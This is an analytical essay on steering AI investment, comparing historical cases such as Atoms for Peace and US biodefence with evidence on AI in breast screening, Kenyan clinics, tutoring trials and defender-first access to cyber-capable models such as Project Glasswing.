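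India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements didn't provide for international inspections. On 18 May 1974 India used plutonium from CIRUS to set off a nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. The idea of a peaceful explosion had a precedent, because the United States had explored using nuclear explosions for huge civil engineering works in Project Plowshare.

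India might have built a bomb without the aid. It had set up an atomic energy commission in 1948, its scientists were very capable, and other countries were willing to sell it reactors. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave India a strong motive. The aid probably brought India's first test forward, but nobody can say by how many years.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann suggests that the aid lowers the cost of a bomb and makes leaders more confident that they could build one. But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil help, which may explain some of the link.

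Matthew Kroenig puts more weight on a narrower group of transfers, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. If Kroenig is right, countries can share hospital isotopes and ordinary power reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold these. Nicholas Miller goes further and argues that the link between nuclear energy and the bomb is overstated. A nuclear power programme gives a country more technical ability, but it also makes a secret weapons programme more likely to attract attention and gives the country more to lose if its suppliers cut it off.

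Miller's argument is close to the best defence of Atoms for Peace, which is that it got countries to accept inspections. Most governments wouldn't have let foreign inspectors into their nuclear sites without getting something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this exchange explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they could get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

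It's hard to know how much the exchange of aid for inspections helped. Sandberg concludes that it was impossible to keep the general secrets of nuclear weapons but feasible to restrict raw materials, processes and key components, and that political pressure did more than legal rules. Many countries also went without nuclear weapons because an ally that had them offered protection. But CIRUS is a poor test of the exchange, because the suppliers provided the reactor without securing inspections. After 1974 the main suppliers formed a group to agree on stricter export rules. The United States has spent decades recovering the highly enriched uranium it once sent abroad as reactor fuel.

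The first premise did not hold for Atoms for Peace, because the peaceful and military uses of the technology shared materials, equipment and skills. Nor did the fifth, at least in India, where help with research reactors also helped the weapons programme. The sponsors were warned of both problems. In 1946 an official American report described the peaceful and military development of atomic energy as largely "interchangeable and interdependent". In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pointed out to the US secretary of state that spreading reactors would also spread material for bombs.

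Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but that offers limited reassurance about AI. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and a supplier can stop sending fuel. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't track the copies or cut off access. Any conditions therefore have to be set before the model is handed over, and they achieve little if the recipient can keep a full copy after breaking them.

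### American biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. The government responded by expanding research on dangerous germs. Annual spending on biodefence at the National Institutes of Health rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion by 2003, and in 2004 Congress set aside a further $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs.

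The increase in research led to more laboratories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 415 registered high-containment laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. By then about 15,000 people had permission to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The auditors also found that no federal agency was responsible for determining how many such laboratories the country needed or their combined risk.

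This mattered because the FBI eventually concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins died in 2008 before facing trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later said that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle the question. If the FBI was right, the attack came from within biodefence, and the government responded by training many more people in the same skills.

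A hypothetical example shows how effective the new vaccines and drugs would have to be to offset this. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an attack in any year, and attackers without access add 2% to the yearly risk. Increasing the number of people with access from 5,000 to 15,000 would raise the total yearly risk from about 2.5% to about 3.5%. The new defences would then have to remove more than 29% of the risk to leave the country safer than before. That may be quite achievable for anthrax or smallpox, because a stockpile of drugs or vaccine could save most potential victims, but it is much less likely for a germ that nobody has prepared for.

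Accidents add to the risk. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control failed to kill its anthrax samples properly, potentially exposing dozens of workers. In 2015 the military discovered that one of its sites had been mistakenly sending out live anthrax for years. Neither accident caused a known outbreak. Published research can also spread the danger. In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health made a deadly bird flu virus able to pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics feared that the papers would also guide an attacker.

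The countermeasures are a serious argument in favour of US biodefence spending. The United States now has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, new treatments for anthrax, and an antiviral drug developed for smallpox. It also paid over $1 billion towards a safer smallpox vaccine, which became the main vaccine against mpox when the disease spread worldwide in 2022. The agency that Congress created in 2006 to develop such products later handled many of the contracts for Operation Warp Speed. But millions of doses of the safer vaccine had expired by the time mpox arrived, and only about 2,400 were ready to use in the United States.

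The programme may well have reduced the risk from the few germs it concentrated on. Its effect on the total risk from biology is uncertain, because the extra access is permanent while the stockpiles expire. The fifth premise was the weak one, and a sponsor could have seen this within months of the attack, when investigators identified the anthrax as a strain that American laboratories used. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists protested that biodefence was drawing money away from research on more common diseases.

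The government could have got much of the protection while giving fewer people access to dangerous pathogens. Developing an anthrax vaccine requires some people to handle anthrax, but better masks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine factories mostly don't. The government could have concentrated the work that does require handling pathogens in fewer laboratories. Someone funding AI for biodefence can likewise choose between tools that help build these general protections and a model with expert knowledge of virology.

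### Signs of the same faults in AI

| Cause of failure | Case | Sign in an AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| The basic science was missing | War on Cancer | Officials set a date for making superintelligence safe, but researchers can't agree on how to test a solution |
| The market changed | Synthetic Fuels Corporation | The tool is worth funding only if general models stay expensive |
| General technology overtook a single technical bet | Fifth Generation project | The latest general model matches the funded system on the system's own tests |
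| Peaceful and harmful uses shared the same materials and skills | Atoms for Peace | Recipients can keep a dual-use model after breaking the conditions |
| Defensive research widened access to the danger | US biodefence after 2001 | Nobody keeps count of the people who can use the unrestricted model |

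## Steering AI into health and education

A programme that avoids these faults still has to produce a tool that works and that people use. This is the sixth premise of the steering argument. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly in health and education, because they can give a tool to randomly chosen clinics or classrooms and compare the results with the rest.

### Getting a tool into hospitals and schools

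An AI product that helps diagnose patients usually needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most for reading images. Makers can often get approval by showing that a device is similar to one already on sale, without running a trial that follows patients. That gets tools to hospitals sooner, but leaves the hospitals to find out whether the tools help.

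Approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for a tool either. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found that only two uses of AI, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. Hospitals also buy AI out of their general budgets, so the claims understate how much they use it. Still, when an insurer or health service agrees to reimburse a tool, its maker gains the kind of guaranteed buyer that helped with vaccines. But when makers are paid for each use, they earn the same whether or not the patient benefits.

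Governments can also make patient data easier to share. In 2025 the British government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, promised up to £600 million for a service that will give researchers secure access to health records through a single point of entry. Such a service depends on patients trusting whoever holds their data. England abandoned an earlier scheme, care.data, in 2016 after complaints that officials hadn't properly told patients about it.

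Schools can usually buy a tutoring product without any evidence that pupils learn from it, so the purchase contract is the main way to influence these products. The contract can require a small pilot, protect pupils' data and withhold payment until the product works. Teacher training also matters, because teachers largely decide whether pupils use the software in class and what they use it for.

### Who is paying, and with what

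Governments, foundations and AI companies announced large sums for these sectors in 2025 and 2026, but the totals include very different things.

| Commitment | Announced size | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Rural Health Transformation Program (US government) | $50 billion over five years | Public money for rural health care, with AI as one of many permitted uses |
| Microsoft Elevate | More than $4 billion over five years | Cash and Microsoft's own AI and cloud services, for schools, colleges and nonprofits |
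| Google's programme for American higher education | $1 billion over three years | Cash, cloud credits and the value of free access to paid AI tools |
| Health Data Research Service (British government and Wellcome) | Up to £600 million | Public and charitable money |
| OpenAI Foundation's health data programme | More than $125 million | Grants |
| Horizon 1000 (Gates Foundation and OpenAI) | $50 million | Money, technology and technical help for 1,000 African clinics |
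| National Academy for AI Instruction (an American teachers' union) | $23 million over five years | Money and some technical help from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The health data projects are the clearest cases of new money for AI. The American rural health fund is the largest item, but states can spend it on much besides AI. The law that created it also cut far more from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, than it gave the fund.

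The Microsoft and Google totals combine cash with the companies' own products, so it is hard to tell how much of them is money. Suppose a company gives a million students a free year of a chatbot that normally costs $20 a month. It can report a gift of $240 million, although most of those students would never have paid for it. The students may benefit a great deal, but the gift also works as advertising, because if one in ten subscribes afterwards, the company earns $24 million a year.

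Companies can also pressure schools to adopt AI. Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*, reports that Google said it would stop schools from using its search engine unless they opted in to AI. That may give more pupils access to AI, but the increase wouldn't show that schools wanted it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the best evidence that AI works in routine health care comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit there and in colonoscopy.

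Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). The software sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. It also helped the radiologists spot tumours.

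Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that appeared at screening or before the next round, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. In interim results from the same trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Some tumours found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. Gommers and colleagues therefore concentrated on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The news site ecancer reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the trial can support. The trial met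 its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse by this measure, but it hasn't shown whether AI saves lives.

The gains may also depend on how a clinic uses the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with the first human reader in five screening services. For every 1,000 women, the AI found about two more cancers than the human reader (9.33 against 7.54) and recalled about ten more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%).

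Screening services have a strong reason to adopt a tool like this. Many programmes are short of radiologists, and radiologists in Germany's programme look at hundreds of images a week, most of them showing no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the Swedish trial used Transpara, a commercial product that reads only breast images. The Swedish Cancer Society and Swedish public bodies funded the trial. They paid for evidence that other health services can use, rather than for developing a new product. Such evidence is a good target for outside money because a company that funds a trial like this also helps its competitors.

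### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

General medicine is harder to measure. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who complete three years of study and an internship, treat everything from infections to high blood pressure. Penda's AI Consult tool sends their typed notes to OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, which checks for mistakes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

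Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to these clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several authors work for Penda or OpenAI.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because some clinics had far more patients in one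 group than in the other.

Expert reviewers judged that AI did improve the written diagnoses and treatment plans. The better plans may have had little effect on patients' outcomes because nearly all the patients recovered anyway. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians also ignored some of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57%, and disregarded it in 23%. They had to open an earlier version themselves, and it reached only about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for AI in health is now putting models to use, rather than the models themselves. Penda made hundreds of small design decisions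 to avoid wearing its staff out with alerts.

Before Penda used AI, its clinics had simpler software that, from 2019, gave reminders based on fixed rules. Within a year, the reminders and other efforts to improve quality had raised compliance with treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%, so AI Consult had less left to fix. A clinic with neither system might do better to buy the reminders first.

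The AI cost about four cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the tool, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Clinicians who come to rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. A study of four Polish colonoscopy centres found that after doctors began using AI, they detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

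### A drug that still has years to go

AI for drug discovery takes much longer to reach patients. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval. The company used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and it calls the trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug discovered with generative AI.

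In an earlier 12-week trial of 71 patients, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. Each dose group had fewer than 20 patients, so the larger trial could easily give a less impressive result. AI can speed up the design of a molecule, but doctors still have to test it in people, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

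### When a government bought adoption

The United States has already paid hospitals to adopt a technology on a large scale. In 2009 the HITECH Act offered hospitals and doctors roughly $30 billion to use electronic health records, with later penalties for those who didn't. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. Annual growth in adoption rose from about 3 to 14 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from almost zero to about 3 among ineligible ones.

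Much of the money went to hospitals that would have bought the systems anyway. Using a broader measure of adoption, David Dranove and colleagues found that 77% of independent hospitals had electronic records by 2011. They estimated that without the subsidy the figure would have been 67%, reaching 77% in 2013. The subsidy therefore brought adoption forward by about two years, at a cost of $48 million for each extra hospital.

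The value of those two years is disputed. In 2005 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, predicted that health information technology could save more than $80 billion a year, but their colleagues wrote in 2013 that this hadn't happened. The economist Leila Agha studied hospitals that adopted such systems before the subsidy and found slightly higher bills and little effect on patients' health. A later study linked electronic records to higher death rates at first, then to lower ones as hospitals gained experience and added functions. Doctors also complain about the typing, and researchers who observed American doctors in 2016 found that the doctors spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

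Supporters can answer that other tools depend on electronic records. AI Consult works because Penda's staff were already typing their notes into an electronic record system. But American hospitals often couldn't exchange records, partly because they could earn the early payments by using a system while sharing little. A government that subsidises AI in hospitals could make the same mistake by paying for licences instead of results.

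### Tutors that help and tutors that don't

In education, even well-run trials have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 high-school students had access to AI during maths practice. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version with instructions designed to protect learning, which gave hints written with teachers. The ordinary chatbot improved scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor by 127%.

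The researchers then gave the students an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, apparently because they had relied on it for answers. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but although it had greatly improved students' practice work, it did not improve their exam scores to match. A school that judged either product by pupils' homework would have greatly overestimated how much it helped them learn.

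Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a more encouraging result from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let half of them use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test right after and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. The gains lasted for students who asked the AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways too.

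The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they tested different students on different tasks. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent as much time learning, on average, as those without, but at home students may use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, a commercial maths platform, and found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. Four of its authors work for the company that owns the platform. The study wasn't an experiment, and FutureEd cautions that it doesn't settle how much students use AI or how much harm this does.

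Trials in poorer countries have also found benefits. In Nigeria, secondary-school pupils used Microsoft Copilot in teacher-guided after-school sessions for six weeks. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. In Ghana, a trial of about 1,000 pupils found a gain of 0.37 standard deviations from an AI maths tutor used on WhatsApp for two half-hour sessions a week. Both trials added AI sessions to normal lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra study time.

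Human tutors can also supervise the AI. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi describe a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. Expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted and sent 76.4% with almost no changes. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. This suggests that the AI can save tutors time, but it doesn't show that the AI is ready to work without them.

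Small studies have produced some of the most extreme results, so a minister who read only about the most successful pilot would expect far too much. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of AI in maths teaching, includes one study of 60 pupils with a gain of 1.62 standard deviations and another of 86 with a loss of 0.40. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues had 943 pupils, and its combined effect was 0.03.

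Most of this research also tested models that companies have since replaced. Shorter trials could help. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a method for schools to run quick randomised comparisons themselves. Its example compares Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, with pupils' usual revision. A government could write trials like this into its tutoring contracts and repeat them whenever a supplier changes its model.

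### Laptops in Peru, a chatbot in Los Angeles

One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to give cheap, sturdy computers to children in poor countries. It advertised a $100 laptop, but governments paid about $200, according to *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024). Peru received 902,000 of them, which comes to about $180 million, not including training or repairs.

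The government gave the laptops to randomly chosen rural schools. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reports the first trial, which covered 318 schools. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but after 15 months it had no effect on test scores or enrolment.

*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed another 531 schools for ten years, since supporters could reasonably say that 15 months was too short for teachers to learn how to use the laptops. It found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university. Slightly fewer pupils moved up to the next grade on time.

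The laptops reached the children, who became better at using that model, but the lessons hardly changed. The plan included 40 hours of training for teachers, but many never received it, and on average the programme didn't improve teachers' digital skills. The same team writes in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026) that the main challenge is often effective use rather than availability. Giving every pupil a chatbot account could fail in the same way.

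The Los Angeles school district barely got its AI chatbot into use. It launched Ed, a personal assistant for pupils and their families, in March 2024. The superintendent said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", according to Education Week (2024). The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years. Fortune (2026) reports that about three months after the launch, the district had paid $3 million and dropped the supplier, AllHere. AllHere went bankrupt, and prosecutors charged its founder with fraud.

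LA School Report describes AllHere as a small firm with little or no experience of AI. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that experts now advise districts to check suppliers carefully, test a product with a small group first, and distrust any AI tool that promises to do everything. The Los Angeles district's 2013 plan to give every pupil an iPad had already faltered because teachers had too little training and few classrooms used the devices.

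The failure may also have made it harder for better tools to be considered. In September 2026 the district blocked all generative AI on pupils' devices, which surprised parents and its own school board, according to LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). LA Local's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) gives the official reason as a new screen-time policy, so the ban might have happened even without the scandal.

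### Does success here make AI less dangerous?

The best argument that improving health care and schooling reduces the danger from AI is that healthy, well-informed societies cope better with disasters. Good clinics detect an outbreak sooner and treat more of the people who fall ill. Educated voters may be harder to deceive and better at judging what their governments do about AI.

There is some evidence for this, but it doesn't support health spending in general. A study of COVID-19 in 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. Countries' scores for pandemic preparedness, which include the capacity of the health system, didn't predict how well they did. If trust is what matters, an AI tool helps only if it increases people's trust in their doctors and officials, and a fiasco like the one in Los Angeles could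 reduce it.

The evidence on education also favours specific lessons. In a 2020 experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed Americans a few short tips on spotting false news, which improved their ability to tell false news from real news by about 26%. Tutoring in fractions probably wouldn't improve that ability. If pupils use AI to avoid thinking, more AI in schools could leave the public less informed.

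If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, most of the benefit of better education will also come too late to affect how society handles it. A ten-year-old who gets an excellent AI tutor in 2026 won't be able to vote until the mid-2030s in most countries.

The opposite worry is that success in these sectors gives AI companies more money for general models. Students are already a big part of the market. Contractor and Reyes report that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, college-age people send nearly half of its messages, and over a quarter of those messages relate to learning. This demand grew largely without subsidies, so a grant for tutoring adds little to it.

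The size of the effect depends on what a government buys. Transpara's sales don't directly fund a general model. A billion clinic visits a year, at four cents each, would bring a model's developer $40 million, far less than the cost of one leading model. American public schools have about 50 million pupils, and a $2-a-month chatbot subscription for each would cost $1.2 billion a year. That could pay for four leading models at $300 million each, although it is less than 0.5% of what the largest technology companies invest in AI annually.

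These uses may speed up AI more through politics than through money. Popular medical tools could make voters and politicians less willing to restrict the models behind them, and companies could cite the benefits to patients when they argue against new rules. Or people might see that a narrow tool can find tumours and conclude that hospitals don't need the most powerful models. Nobody has measured either effect.

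On this evidence, a narrow tool such as the mammogram reader has almost no effect on the danger, and a national contract for a general chatbot has a small, uncertain effect that is more likely to be harmful than helpful. Neither effect is a good reason to refuse a tool that helps patients or pupils, but a foundation that pays for one shouldn't count it as spending on safety.

Some health projects could also serve a defensive purpose if their designers planned for it. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, and their software already reads the notes from each visit. It could also look for unusual clusters of symptoms, which might be the first sign of a natural or deliberate outbreak. That would need its own trial, because checking one patient's treatment is a different task from spotting a pattern across a city.

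## Giving defenders an advantage

An outbreak monitor in Penda's clinics would be a defensive by-product of health spending. Other programmes exist mainly for defence, and the most instructive so far are in computer security. In 2026 AI companies gave selected defenders powerful models they withheld from the public, and there is now some evidence of what those defenders fixed.

### Why one tool can help either side

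The offence–defence balance is how hard attacking is compared with defending, with a given level of technology. The political scientist Robert Jervis popularised the idea in 1978 to explain wars, which are more tempting when conquest is easy. A better tool for finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so the balance in computer security depends on who gets the tool first, who can act on its findings, and how long repairs take.

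Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that as both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. Both sides use equally good tools, which search independently. If each tool has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 62% chance of finding a way in. With tools that find half the flaws, this rises to almost 100%, but with tools that find 99% of them, it falls to 18% because the defenders miss so few.

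This assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they use the 99% tool but repair only 95% of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance of success rises from 18% to 70%. If they repair only half, the attacker is almost certain to succeed, and a better tool won't help. The model overstates the danger in one respect, because a well-designed network has other protections behind each program. It still suggests that a funder who pays for finding flaws but not for fixing them could leave defenders worse off.

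### What a 90-day head start protects

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately. By convention they publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch and users time to install it. Attackers move quickly after disclosure, with 71% of vulnerability exploitation starting within a week, according to the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026).

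A head start protects only the systems that defenders repair before it ends. In 2021 data reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the legal industry fixed 68% of critical flaws within 90 days, while telecommunications companies fixed 29%. If each sector had 1,000 such flaws and attackers got a flaw-finding tool as good as the defenders' on day 91, the legal industry would still have 320 flaws open and telecommunications companies would have 710.

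The table extends this to shorter and longer head starts, assuming each sector keeps fixing the same share of its remaining flaws every day.

| Time available for repairs | Legal industry: share fixed | Telecoms: share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 43% | 16% |
| 90 days | 68% | 29% |
| 180 days | 90% | 50% |

The 45-day row may be the most realistic, because users can't install a patch until someone has written it. For telecoms companies, doubling the head start from 90 to 180 days would raise the share fixed from 29% to 50%. If they patched as fast as the legal industry, the share would reach 68% without a longer head start.

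More recent data also show slow repairs. *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), a study by the credit-rating agency Moody's, covered the internet-facing systems of about 9,500 organisations. Half of the flaws that criminals were known to exploit were no longer visible after 87 days, and half of the other flaws after 107 days. In 2025, attackers took an average of 44 days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw.

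Studies disagree about which sectors are slowest to repair flaws. Moody's found that banks are quick and that telecoms and education are slow. An older study by SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, put finance among the slowest sectors, with a median of 426 days, and utilities among the fastest, with 270. The two studies covered different flaws and organisations, so a funder should measure repair times in the group it wants to protect.

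Average repair speed may also be the wrong target. Moody's found no clear link between a sector's average repair time and how often attackers breached it, probably because attackers need only one opening and often use a serious flaw that has gone unfixed for a long time. In a security company's data from 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Fixing the oldest dangerous flaws could therefore protect an organisation more than fixing new ones a little faster.

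### Choosing who gets access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed in 2025 that AI developers shape access to models with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It calls this differential access and describes three versions, for increasingly dangerous models:

- Promote access: the developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with subsidies.
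- Manage access: the developer checks who users are, monitors what they do, and favours those whose work protects many others.
- Deny by default: only a few carefully vetted defenders can use the model. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments can.

Even the strictest version should leave some defenders with access, because attackers may steal a model, build their own, or use an open one that is almost as good.

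The Institute chooses defenders by considering how much harm an attack on an organisation would cause, and whether the organisation could use the model well and keep it secure. A large software supplier ranks high on both criteria, and each of its repairs can protect thousands of customers.

Hospitals and small utilities are especially hard to help. An attack on one could kill people, but it may have no security specialist, so it's risky to give it a tool that can also find ways into other hospitals. Repairs are also difficult, because a hospital can't switch off its scanners whenever a patch arrives and often has to wait for the manufacturer to provide one. Moody's notes that updates to industrial equipment need extensive testing and planned shutdowns, and that older systems may have no updates at all. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most serving fewer than 3,300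 people, so a developer can't realistically vet and train them all.

The Institute suggests giving access to someone who can act on their behalf. A developer could offer early access to companies that make security products for utilities, or a government could keep the most dangerous model to itself and use it to test hospitals' defences. Either way, somebody still has to install the patches. In 2024 ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, announced a programme of more than $50 million for tools that test patches on a simulated copy of a hospital's network before installing them on the real one.

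### A contest in automatic repair

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Together they found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. On average, a task cost about $152 and a patch took 45 minutes.

These are impressive results for systems built on 2025 models, and they suggest that writing a repair needn't be much slower than finding the flaw. But the contest required only a working patch, so it didn't test whether a busy volunteer would accept the patch or a water company would install it. The three winning teams shared $8.5 million, while DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to get the technology into software that critical infrastructure uses.

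DARPA also required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. That lets any defender use them, but attackers can use them too.

### What the AI companies' defenders fixed

In spring 2026, OpenAI managed who could use its cybersecurity models, while Anthropic started closer to denying access by default. Neowin reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to thousands of developers, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few selected companies. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a stronger model. The Decoder says that OpenAI reserved its least restricted version for authorised defenders of critical infrastructure, and that it performed about as well as Mythos on tests of cyberattack skills.

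Anthropic has published more about the results of its programme, Project Glasswing, which began with roughly 50 partners. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June the company added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible because their repairs protect the most people, but few local hospitals or water companies would qualify.

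Partners checking their own code made quick progress. Anthropic reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model in an earlier version. Businesses using a weaker, publicly available model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

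Fixes for open-source software came much more slowly, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they would have time to write fixes.

The pace of fixes didn't improve much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by a security company, notes that by November Anthropic's public record for open-source software listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months.

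That is less than 0.6% fixed, but the comparison is harsh because Anthropic hadn't yet published details of most of those findings. Figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) show 5,276 published findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawals. About 4% of those had a recorded fix. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, so the company's record probably misses some repairs. The record also doesn't cover the partners' own code. Even so, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported have no recorded fix.

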